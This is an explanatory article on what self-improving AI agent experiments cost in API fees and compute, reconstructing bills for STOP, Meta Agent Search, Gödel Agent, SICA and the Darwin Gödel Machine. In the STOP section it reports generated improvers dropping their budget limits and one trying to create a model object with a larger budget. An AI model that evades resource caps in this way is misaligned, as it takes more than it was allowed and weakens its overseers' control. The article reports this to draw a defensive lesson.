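# What self-improving AI agent experiments cost, in dollars and compute

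## What is a self-improving agent experiment, and how is its cost counted?

A self-improving AI agent is a program built around a large language model that edits its own code and uses test results to decide which edits to keep. Researchers have published experiments with such agents since 2023, alongside related work in which AI systems carry out AI research or train other models. Some of the papers report a cost, such as about $22,000 for one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. These figures are easy to misread because one paper reports the cost of a single run, another reports only the cost of using the finished agent, and the units (dollars, GPU-hours, CPU-hours) have no fixed conversion rate.

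### The agent and the loop

Every agent of this kind has a base model, which is an already trained language model, and a scaffold. On its own, the base model can only take in text and return text, not open a file or run a program. The scaffold adds prompts, memory, tools, and the code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its answer. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and Σ is the scaffold.

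A scaffold can be very small. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) starts with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and a loop that writes a solution, runs the unit tests and retries once. An edit changes those few lines of text and code.

The usual loop is to propose an edit, build the new agent, test it, keep or discard it, and repeat. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. At each step the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers that have few working offspring. A separate model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement. The parent makes that change to its own codebase, which produces a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on problems from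 a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code, even with a poor score, and otherwise discards it. The published run went through 80 rounds. One surviving edit let the agent replace a single string in a file, whereas the original tool could only overwrite the whole file.

The name comes from the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a real coding agent, so the experiments use tests instead, and each test costs money.

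Self-improvement loops differ in when they test their agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) treats the process as a search through a tree of agents. At every step, the search chooses whether to expand the tree, by having an agent write a modified child, or to evaluate an existing agent on one more task. Earlier systems tested each child on a batch of tasks as soon as it was created, so an agent that had failed nine tasks in a row could go on using up tests.

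Two benchmarks recur in these experiments. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Software developers screened the issues by hand, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). An agent gets an issue and the code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because many of the tasks that models still fail have faulty tests, and because frontier models were trained on some of the answers.

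Polyglot consists of 225 programming exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the standard procedure, in which a model that fails an exercise receives the test results and tries again.

A Polyglot attempt is usually much cheaper than a SWE-bench attempt because most Polyglot exercises need a solution in one file, while a SWE-bench repair may involve changing several files in a large project. The faults in SWE-bench Verified make the scores that experiments report on it less reliable, but they don't affect the cost figures.

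### Three kinds of experiment

Agents that edit their scaffold don't change the base model's weights, so their cost is mostly calls to a hosted model. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, which take substantial computation. "Darwin Gödel Machine" says that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training script, but leaves this for future work because training is so compute-intensive.

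In a research pipeline, an agent receives a research problem, writes code, runs experiments, and in some systems also writes the paper. The hardware that runs the experiments is usually an additional cost. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, reports that one full pass costs over 300 dollars in API credits, plus about 360 dollars for time on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The findings might improve AI systems, but they are not normally used to improve the agent that produced them, so these pipelines are only loosely "self-improving".

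In the remaining kind of experiment, the loop trains a model. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave each of ten agents a budget of API credit and 1,000 GPU-hours, and had them train language models. Four agents each used more than 90% of their GPU-hours, but Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, so an agent's budget is a poor estimate of what its run cost.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization alone does not make self-improvement recursive; the system has to get better at producing the next improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper includes a test of this. The best result on the SWE-bench tasks was 50% when improved agents wrote the edits, and 39% in a comparison run where the original agent wrote them all. This is some evidence for recursion on one benchmark, and the cost of the comparison run has to be counted too.

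### The units

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| API cost | Dollars a provider charges for the text its model reads and writes | The machines that run the agent's code and the tests; what the computation cost the provider |
| GPU-hour | One graphics processor in use for one hour | The type of GPU, its price and how hard it worked; calls to outside models |
| Allocated CPU-hour | One ordinary processor reserved for one hour, busy or idle | All model computation on the provider's servers |
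| FLOP | One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers | Money, time, and the efficiency of the hardware |

Providers charge for text by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the price depends on the type of token. *SelfSearch* (2026) lists the prices for GPT-5.6 Luna, per million tokens, as $0.20 for input, $0.02 for cached input (text the provider has recently processed and can reuse) and $1.20 for output. At those prices, 100 million tokens cost $2 if they are all cached input, $20 if they are all fresh input and $120 if they are all output. If a paper gives only a token total, the cost could therefore vary by a factor of sixty. The cached share can be large because an agent tends to resend its whole history with every call.

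Wang and colleagues compare their runs with earlier ones in allocated CPU-hours, an odd unit for this purpose. The count includes time when the processor is idle because the agent is waiting for the model to reply, and it excludes the expensive part of the work, which runs on the provider's GPUs. A group could cut its CPU-hours by switching to a provider that answers faster and save nothing on its API bill. CPU-hours are still somewhat useful for comparing two methods that call the same model in the same way.

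FLOP are used mostly in estimates for training runs. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP reliably requires both the chip's speed and the share of that speed the program achieves. For example, a chip capable of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, performs 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, in an hour.

### Adding up a run

For an agent that edits its scaffold, one formula covers most of the bill:

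run cost = agents tested × task attempts per agent × cost per attempt + cost of writing the edits

A hypothetical run tests 50 new agents on 100 tasks each. Each attempt costs 0.50 dollars, and each agent requires one edit, which costs 4 dollars to write. The tests cost 50 × 100 × 0.50 = 2,500 dollars and the edits cost 50 × 4 = 200 dollars, so the total is 2,700 dollars, of which testing is 93%.

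Suppose the run instead tests agents in stages. Every agent first tries 10 tasks, and only those that pass, say half, go on to the other 90. The number of attempts falls from 5,000 to 50 × 10 + 25 × 90 = 2,750, and the total cost falls to 1,575 dollars. Real experiments also use stages. In one setting of *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries 10 tasks first and gets the full set of 100 only if it solves at least one. With staged testing, "attempts per agent" is an average, which is low when the loop writes many broken agents.

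With a cheaper benchmark, the edits make up a larger share of the cost. If all 50 agents again attempt the full 100 tasks, but at 0.05 dollars per attempt, testing costs 250 dollars. The edits still cost 200 dollars, which is nearly half the total. *Hyperagents* describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces the edits. One of its cost estimates includes 33 million tokens for self-modification and 50.6 million for task evaluation, so self-modification takes about two fifths of the tokens. A paper that counts only the tests can therefore leave out a large part of the cost.

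Darzi and colleagues give exact values for the first two factors, so their paper is a convenient check on the formula. They budget 9,280 "checker evaluations", or graded attempts, for a Polyglot run. In the version of the search taken from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the run tests the starting agent and 144 children on 64 exercises each, which makes 145 × 64 = 9,280 attempts. This count does not include the dollar cost of an attempt. It also leaves out some of the tokens used to write edits. In Darzi and colleagues' own method, the model proposes eight edits at each search step and the checker tests one, so the other seven use tokens but are not counted.

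The formula needs adjusting for the other kinds of experiment. When a loop trains a model, making the new version takes GPU-hours as well as tokens, and the last term can exceed the first. A research pipeline may have no population of agents, so it is more natural to count projects or papers, each with an API bill and a hardware bill.

### What a reported figure may include

Many papers do not report what their experiments cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight well-known papers introducing agent benchmarks disclosed the cost of running the models in any form. The sample is small and covers benchmark papers rather than self-improvement experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, explains that this gap matters because when two methods run on different budgets,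 readers cannot tell whether the better result came from the method or the larger budget.

When a cost figure exists, it may cover one run or a whole project. Producing a paper can cost 70 or more times as much as repeating one of its runs. A single Polyglot run in Darzi and colleagues takes 9,280 graded attempts, but they report twelve runs for each combination of three methods and two base models, or 72 runs in total. If no two runs share tests, that comes to about 670,000 attempts, not counting their other benchmark.

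Even for a single run, papers differ in which costs they count. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) counts every model call, both for its own system and for the two rival systems it reran, so all its totals include the tokens spent on self-modification. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) counts the tokens for changing and testing agents but leaves out the initial set-up, the final test on unseen tasks and later analysis. The cost reductions in *SelfSearch* cover running the finished agent and exclude the search that found it. Each choice is reasonable for the question its paper asks, but putting the three papers' figures side by side in a table would be misleading.

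Many estimates multiply tokens by a provider's public price, which can differ from what the experimenters paid. *Learn Like Humans* (2026) also estimates the costs of other groups' systems from their published configurations and current API prices. Prices change, so a 2026 estimate for a 2024 experiment may not match the original bill. Discounts and research credits lower what a university pays, and a company that runs its own model pays for hardware and electricity instead of API fees.

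The total usually leaves out pilot runs, even though they cost money too. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives an agent its most extensive test only if the agent scores above 40%, a threshold based on the noise in preliminary runs.

It is harder to decide how to count failed work. Of the 5,391 GPU jobs in *RSI Arena*, 73% ran to completion, 12% were preempted (the cluster took the machine back for other work), 8% were cancelled and 6% failed outright. Counting only completed jobs would leave out any compute the others used. Whole runs can also fail. When Wang and colleagues ran the older Self-Improving Coding Agent for comparison, it hit repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

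Cost estimates almost never include human labour. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that their API bill should be compared with the salaries of engineers who build coding agents by hand. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because their estimate leaves out the time of the five researchers who designed the loop. Benchmarks also take labour to build. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers screened 1,699 problems, with three people reviewing each one, and every later experiment that uses the benchmark gets that work free.

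Finally, nearly every figure excludes the cost of training the base model, which is far higher than the cost of any of these runs. When an experiment calls a model through an API, the price of each token presumably covers a little of that training cost, but only the provider knows how much.

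## What did the first agents that rewrite their own code cost?

Between 2023 and 2025, four research groups published early systems in which a language model writes or rewrites agent code. They reported costs of about $15 to about $7,000. Much of that gap comes from the price of a single test, which is a few cents or less for answering a question with a cheap model and about two dollars for attempting a software repair.

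### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), starts from a short program called an improver. The improver takes a solution to a problem (in the experiments, always a piece of code), a utility function that scores solutions, and a language model, and returns a new solution that should score higher. The first improver, written by hand, prompts the model for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best.

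Because an improver is also a piece of code, it can take itself as input. For that it needs a function that scores improvers, which the paper calls the meta-utility. It runs an improver on a set D of ordinary tasks and averages the scores of the solutions that come back:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

In round t, the current improver I_{t−1} takes the meta-utility û, its own source code and the model L as inputs, and returns its successor, I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L). The model's weights stay fixed.

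The main task was learning parity with noise. A program sees 100 strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the mean score on unseen instances was about 61% with the original improver and rose over one to three rounds. The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, from after four rounds, on five tasks it had not been tuned on. It beat the original improver on all five, raising the score from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem.

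GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model, mostly made its improver worse. Only 3 of 25 runs (12%) improved the score by at least 3%, or about one in eight, so the cheaper model saves money only if its runs cost less than an eighth as much as the stronger model's.

Zelikman and colleagues give the cost as O((budget_u + budget_L) × budget_û), where each budget is the number of times an improver may use a function:

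- budget_û is the number of candidate improvers that one round may score.
- budget_L is the number of times a candidate may call the model while it works on a task.
- budget_u is the number of times it may score a solution to that task.

A candidate uses both the model and the scoring function, so those two budgets add. Every candidate needs its own trial, so the sum is multiplied by budget_û. The O notation drops constant factors, such as the number of tasks in D. Doubling every budget therefore quadruples the cost.

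The researchers' printed code for a related safety test gives values for these terms. A round may score 25 candidates. Each candidate works on five copies of the task, and on each copy it may make five model calls that return up to five responses each. By default, it may also score 26 solutions per copy. That allows (26 + 25) × 25 × 5 = 6,375 operations, of which 3,125 are model responses. The paper reports a similar number, about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per iteration of a run. The other 3,250 operations take almost no compute, because scoring a parity solution means running a few lines of Python for a fraction of a second. Scoring would take much more compute on a benchmark with slow tests, and the researchers mention computational expense as one reason for leaving out standard coding benchmarks.

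The paper gives no dollar total, but the cost can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's 2023 list price for GPT-4, which was $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. If a call reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500, which roughly fits the length of the printed prompts and programs, it costs $0.06. At that rate, an iteration costs about $180, and a run of four iterations about $720. The token counts are assumptions, so the true cost could easily be half or double that.

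When the researchers did not strictly enforce the budget limits, most of the early programs still kept to them. But programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop selected them. Later versions of the improver often dropped the written limits "for simplification", and at least one tried to create a new model object with a larger budget. A spending cap therefore has to be enforced outside the code that the loop can edit.

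### Automated Design of Agentic Systems

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a "meta agent" running on GPT-4o writes new agents, which run on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The meta agent never edits itself, so the system is a forerunner of self-improving agents rather than a full example.

The search keeps an archive that starts with well-known designs, such as having several copies of a model debate an answer. In each iteration, the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes it as a single Python function and revises it twice. The new agent then answers a set of validation questions. If its code crashes, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times. The agent and its score then go into the archive. The search stops after 30 iterations.

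Hu and colleagues ran this on four benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (school mathematics in several languages), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They put the cost at about $300 for "a run within the reasoning and problem-solving domains". This probably means $300 per benchmark, or about $1,200 in total, because they searched separately on each one. However, the $300 could also cover all four.

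Most of the money went on GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, because the designs the search finds call it many times per question. A run on ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, cost about $500. The best agent from that run drafts five solutions, collects comments on each from four simulated reviewers, revises each draft three times and then makes a final choice, which takes up to 41 model calls per puzzle (5 + 20 + 15 + 1).

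Measurement may also have used most of the ARC budget. Each new agent tried 20 validation puzzles five times, and the results guided the search. The researchers then ran every agent five times on 60 further puzzles to plot its progress. If the $500 covers all of this, it paid for 400 attempts by each of 25 agents, or 10,000 attempts at about five cents each. The 7,500 attempts on the further puzzles had no influence on the search, so someone who wanted only the finished agent could skip most of them.

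Whether such a search pays for itself is a separate matter. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated it on the same four benchmarks and compared the cost per correct answer with that of the hand-designed agents. Suppose a hand-designed agent costs c per question and answers a share a correctly. The new agent costs c′ per question, answers a share a′ correctly, and cost C₀ to design. Setting the two costs per correct answer equal gives the number of questions at which the design cost is paid back:

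n = C₀ / (c × a′/a − c′)

If the new agent's running cost has risen by a larger factor than its accuracy, the bottom of the fraction is negative and no amount of use recovers the money. El and colleagues found a break-even point on only two benchmarks, DROP and MMLU, at around 15,000 questions. On MGSM, one version of the search raised accuracy from 38.4% to 51.8%, about a third more correct answers, but never paid for itself, so the new agent must have cost over a third more per question. The measure suits work where someone can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, but it undervalues accuracy where a wrong answer does harm.

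Both break-even points reported by El and colleagues depended on a change to the search method. In the original search, the meta agent reads every earlier design before it writes the next one, so the cost of designing an agent rises steadily through the run. The changed version shows it only the seven starting designs. This kept the design cost flat and produced better agents, with an average test score of 55.9 against 52.2. The averages rest on three runs per setting, and some of the individual scores vary a lot, but there is no sign here that showing the meta agent every earlier design helped.

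### Gödel Agent

The agent in *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rewrites its own code instead of relying on a fixed designer. It inspects its code in memory and replaces parts of it while the program runs, a technique called monkey patching. It has four basic actions: read its own code, test its current way of solving the task, change its code, and start another round. It can also change the code that chooses among these actions.

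The experiments used the same four benchmarks. GPT-4o made the edits, and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. An unrestricted variant could call any model.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search (Hu and colleagues) | Gödel Agent, GPT-3.5 only | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM (% correct) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
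| MMLU (% correct) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA (% correct) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

With GPT-3.5 only, the two automated methods score about the same except on MGSM. The lead there is doubtful, because Hu and colleagues got 67.5% when they started their search from an empty archive. The much higher scores in the last column come mainly from edits that sent questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o, which also raised the agent's running cost.

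Yin and colleagues report a cost of about $15 for 30 self-edits across the four benchmarks, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. They attribute the saving to faster convergence, since the agent adjusts its direction after each piece of feedback. That may explain part of the difference, but the two systems also test differently. Meta Agent Search runs every new design on the whole validation set, while Gödel Agent chooses when to test and can make an edit without a full test. Testing all 30 edits on every validation question, including the five passes over GPQA, would have taken 16,320 attempts. At a total of $15, each attempt would have cost less than a tenth of a cent, even if none of the money went to GPT-4o. Gödel Agent therefore probably ran far fewer tests, unless the $15 is a price per benchmark.

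Its finished agents also tend to be simpler. The MMLU agent shows GPT-3.5 a few worked examples, samples five answers and picks the most common one.

The two figures may also cover different work. The $300 might include final testing on unseen questions (166 for GPQA and 800 for each of the other benchmarks), while the $15 seems to cover only the self-editing. If the $300 is a price per benchmark, the gap between the systems is a factor of 80 rather than 20. The $15 also covers only one cycle of edits on each benchmark, and the researchers ran six, for a total of about $90.

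With so little testing, most of the cost came from resending the agent's history. Gödel Agent keeps a record of its actions and their results, and sends it all to GPT-4o each time it chooses what to do next. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, step 1 sends 2,000, step 2 sends 4,000, and step 30 sends 60,000. The total over 30 steps is 2,000 × (30 × 31)/2 = 930,000 tokens, although the agent produced only 60,000 tokens of new history. A run of 60 steps would send 3.66 million, almost four times as many. Yin and colleagues suggest making the agent forget old entries, so that the total would grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

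In 100 trials on MGSM, 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with, and 4 stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it uses to improve itself. If each trial cost a quarter of the $15, this robustness check cost about $375, or 25 times the headline figure.

A self-edit can also eliminate the API cost of doing a task. In the Game of 24, the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompts, the agent replaced the model call with an ordinary search program that solved every puzzle. This only works when a short conventional program can do the task.

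### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) moved from question answering to software engineering. Its system, SICA, is a coding agent that edits its own entire Python codebase. After each round of tests, the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier agents and their results, picks an improvement and writes the next version. The starting agent could open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and hand work to sub-agents. An overseer, run as a separate model call every 30 seconds by default, checks whether the agent is stuck. This adds about four calls to an average attempt.

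"Best" here takes account of cost. SICA ranks its agents by

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

and halves the result if the agent runs out of time. Under this formula, saving a dollar per problem is worth as much as five percentage points of score, and saving a minute is worth ten. An agent that gave up at once on every problem, at no cost, would get 0.5, the same as one that solved everything just within the limits of $10 and five minutes.

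In practice, rewarding lower cost had little effect. The average cost per problem moved between $1.58 and $2.70 with no clear trend. It started at $1.91 and ended at $1.70, a saving worth about one percentage point of score. The last agent used more tokens per problem than the first (0.30 million against 0.24 million), and its lower cost may be partly due to a larger share of cached text.

The scores improved much more. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, SICA rose from 17% to 53% by iteration 14, then fell to 51%. On 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, it rose from 65% to 71%. With only 50 problems, chance alone moves a SWE-bench score near 50% by about seven points either way, and iteration 13 had scored only 27%. The five-minute limit also lowered the first agent's score. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing,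 which would raise scores less on a benchmark without such tight limits.

Self-editing improved results little in a separate experiment on mathematics competition problems and GPQA. o3-mini, which SICA used as a reasoning sub-agent, scored 87% and 79% on these tests by itself, while the whole starting agent averaged 76%. In many attempts, the main agent simply passed the question to o3-mini. The researchers suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted a model already trained to reason. Because better scaffolding could add little, most of the money spent on such a run would be wasted.

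The 15-iteration coding run cost about $7,000 in API fees, mostly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average costs per problem for all 16 agents, including the starting one, add up to $32.36. Testing every agent on the 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench therefore cost about $3,200, or 46% of the total, assuming those problems were average in price. The researchers also built two benchmarks of their own, one on editing files and one on finding definitions in a codebase. If each of these had 50 problems too, testing on all four benchmarks would have cost about $6,500, or 92% of the total, leaving about $35 for each edit. Robeyns and colleagues describe a pass through the benchmarks as "even more expensive" than the editing step before it, so testing probably took between half and nine tenths of the money.

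This makes a bad idea expensive, since the loop runs a full round of tests before it can reject the edit. Early ideas also shaped later ones. When the agent began with a weak idea, such as caching open files, it tended to keep proposing variations of it, and the researchers warn that results may therefore differ a lot from run to run. They report only one run on the coding benchmarks, and measuring this variation would take several more at about $7,000 each.

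SICA's bill was high because each attempt was expensive. Its 1,600 attempts on the two public coding benchmarks cost about $3,200, or $2 each, while the ARC search by Hu and colleagues made about 10,000 attempts for $500, or 5 cents each. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, used the same kind of expensive test over 80 rounds instead of SICA's 15, and cost about three times as much.

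## What did the Darwin Gödel Machine's 22,000 dollars pay for?

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks. Most of the money went to testing new agents, about half of which were broken. The run would have cost much more if the system had not stopped testing the broken agents early.

### How the search works

Each of the 80 iterations makes one new agent by having an archived agent edit its own code. The system draws this parent at random, favouring strong agents with few offspring but never ruling any out. o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, proposes the edit in the style of a GitHub issue, so the parent can treat it as an ordinary coding task. The new agent then goes through up to three stages of testing:

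1. It tries 10 SWE-bench tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
2. A working agent tries 50 more tasks and joins the archive with its score.
3. If the agent has solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two, it tries another 140, which gives a more accurate score.

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet powers the agents both when they edit themselves and when they take the tests. Two iterations run at a time, so each takes about eight hours.

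Keeping weak agents in the archive costs money, because some of them become parents of agents that also need testing, but it helped in this run. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have dropped both.

The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. Zhang and colleagues left these rules fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they expect that evolving them too could take exponentially more compute for the same gains.

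### What the run achieved

On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. In a separate run on Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search. The researchers then tested the first and best agents on all 225 exercises, where the score rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some shrinkage is normal, because a search that picks the top scorer on 50 exercises tends to pick an agent that was lucky on them.

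That check cost about $19 per agent. The equivalent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would have cost about $2,900 per agent, and the researchers stopped at 200 tasks. On 200 tasks, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 percentage points either way. The sample is also narrow, with 153 tasks from the web framework Django and the rest from two other projects. It doesn't seem unusually easy, though, since OpenHands, an open-source agent built by people, scored 51.0% on these 200 tasks and 53.0% on the full benchmark.

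Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system, at about $10,000 each. In one, the original agent wrote every edit, and performance improved early, then levelled off at 39%. The other, which had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, made very little progress. In that version, one bad edit made later improvements harder.

The researchers argue that a method that keeps improving is better than one that stalls, even if it costs more. The full system gained 30 points for $22,000, or about $730 a point. The version with a fixed editor gained 19 points for $10,000, or about $530 a point. The full system's extra 11 points therefore cost about $12,000, or $1,090 each.

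This comparison gives each version the same number of iterations but not the same budget. With $22,000, someone could run the fixed-editor version twice and keep the better result. A second run might well stall at the same level, but each version was run only once on SWE-bench, so how much the results vary is unknown.

### Taking the bill apart

The paper's cost appendix gives one price for SWE-bench testing, about $350 for 60 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about $5.83 per attempt. At that price, the full $22,000 would buy about 63 tests of 60 tasks each. The bill averages $275 per iteration, enough for about 47 attempts.

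Testing all 80 new agents on 60 tasks would have cost 80 × $350 = $28,000, or $6,000 more than the entire run. Testing them all on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. Staging the tests reduced the cost because only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. The other 39 stopped after 10 tasks, which saved 39 × 50 × $5.83, or about $11,400.

Zhang and colleagues do not divide the $22,000 between testing and editing, but their figures allow a rough reconstruction:

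| Part of the run | Attempts | Cost at $5.83 each |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 tasks, 80 agents | 800 | $4,667 |
| 50 more tasks, 41 working agents | 2,050 | $11,958 |
| 140 more tasks, 6 agents | 840 | $4,900 |
| Writing 80 edits, each priced like one attempt | 80 | $467 |
| Total | 3,770 | $21,992 |

The first two rows follow from the published numbers, and the last two are guesses. An edit is a coding task done by the same model, so it may cost about as much as a test attempt, plus something for the calls to o1. The six agents in the third row are the number that would use up the rest of the money. If these guesses are about right, testing made up 98% of the bill.

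The price per attempt is also uncertain, because it changed during the run. The researchers say that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. For example, one surviving edit makes the agent reset the project and start again if it produces an empty answer or changes only test files, up to three tries in all. Later agents also generate several solutions and use another model call to choose among them. The average attempt can't have cost more than $7.72, because the first two rows alone would then have exceeded $22,000.

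More expensive agents may also explain why the full system cost more than twice as much as its reduced versions over the same number of iterations. A run that finds better agents costs more per attempt and sends more agents on to the 140-task test.

### Why a Polyglot test costs a seventieth as much

Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot exercises cost about $5, or 8 cents an exercise, compared with $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks. The researchers also used a different model for Polyglot, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, partly to avoid the limits on how fast they could call Claude.

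The choice of model seems to account for little of the gap. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard kept by a team at Princeton University, lists the cost of running agents on 50 of the benchmark's tasks. With the open-source agent SWE-Agent, o4-mini (the successor to o3-mini) cost about $250 to $260, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $390 to $400, only about 1.5 times as much.

On Polyglot, the two models cost almost the same. In *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) lists the cost of running the whole benchmark with Aider, a coding agent developed by people, as $18.16 for o3-mini at high reasoning effort and $17.72 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. Epoch AI confirms that Aider's cost figures cover all 225 exercises, so both models cost about 8 cents an exercise, the same as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests.

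Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus cost about $8 per SWE-bench task and 8 cents per Polyglot exercise, a hundredfold difference. Part of this comes from the scaffolds, since SWE-Agent and Aider work differently. The leaderboard's costs also exclude discounts for cached text, so its SWE-bench figures are somewhat too high. But the main cause is that SWE-bench tasks take more work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that many successful SWE-bench attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet took hundreds of turns and over 100,000 tokens.

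As with Gödel Agent, resending the history at every turn makes long attempts expensive. Suppose an attempt takes 100 turns and each adds 400 tokens. The agent sends 400 × (100 × 101)/2, or about 2 million tokens in total. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price of $3 per million input tokens, that costs about $6, close to the $5.83 in the paper. The history stays much shorter in a one-file Polyglot exercise.

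The 70-fold gap applies only to testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote the edits in the Polyglot run, and if each cost $5.83, the 80 edits came to $467. Testing 80 agents on 60 exercises would have cost at most $400. On these assumptions, a Polyglot run cost less than $1,000, over half of it for edits, and the SWE-bench run cost about 25 times as much. The researchers give no total for Polyglot to check this estimate against.

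The cheaper Polyglot run is not a good substitute for the expensive SWE-bench run. Its best agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench tasks, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. But the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot.

### Was it cheaper than paying engineers?

Zhang and colleagues support their comparison with engineers' pay by noting that many leading coding agents come from companies with full-time expert staff, whereas their system performed about as well as the best open-source agent with no human intervention during the run. If we assume an engineer costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $22,000 pays for less than six weeks of work, and building a good coding agent could easily take longer.

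Someone who only wanted a coding agent had no reason to spend $22,000 searching for one, because people had already built agents of about this quality. OpenHands, which was free to download, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude.

Anthropic's results suggest that much of the gain was also easy to get by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent used the same model and the same kinds of tools but scored 20%. One important difference is that Anthropic's editing tool could already replace a chosen string, which its engineers had found to be the most reliable way to edit, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gained this ability only during its search. Time limits may also account for some of the gap, since Anthropic let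 the model work until it finished or reached its context limit.

Anthropic's version was not necessarily cheap. The company says it put a lot of effort into the tools' descriptions and tested how models might misunderstand them, but it doesn't say how many hours this took. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple agent so that any improvement would be easy to see. The money bought evidence that a loop can find such improvements by itself, which has some value to researchers even if the resulting agent is not new.

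The best argument that the money was well spent is that the evolved agent stayed useful when the model changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5, the starting agent scored 19.0% on the 200 tasks and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. With o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. SWE-Agent, which is free, scored 50% to 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the leaderboard's 50 tasks. Because the task samples differ, this is weak evidence that the evolved agent was better than SWE-Agent, but it was at least competitive.

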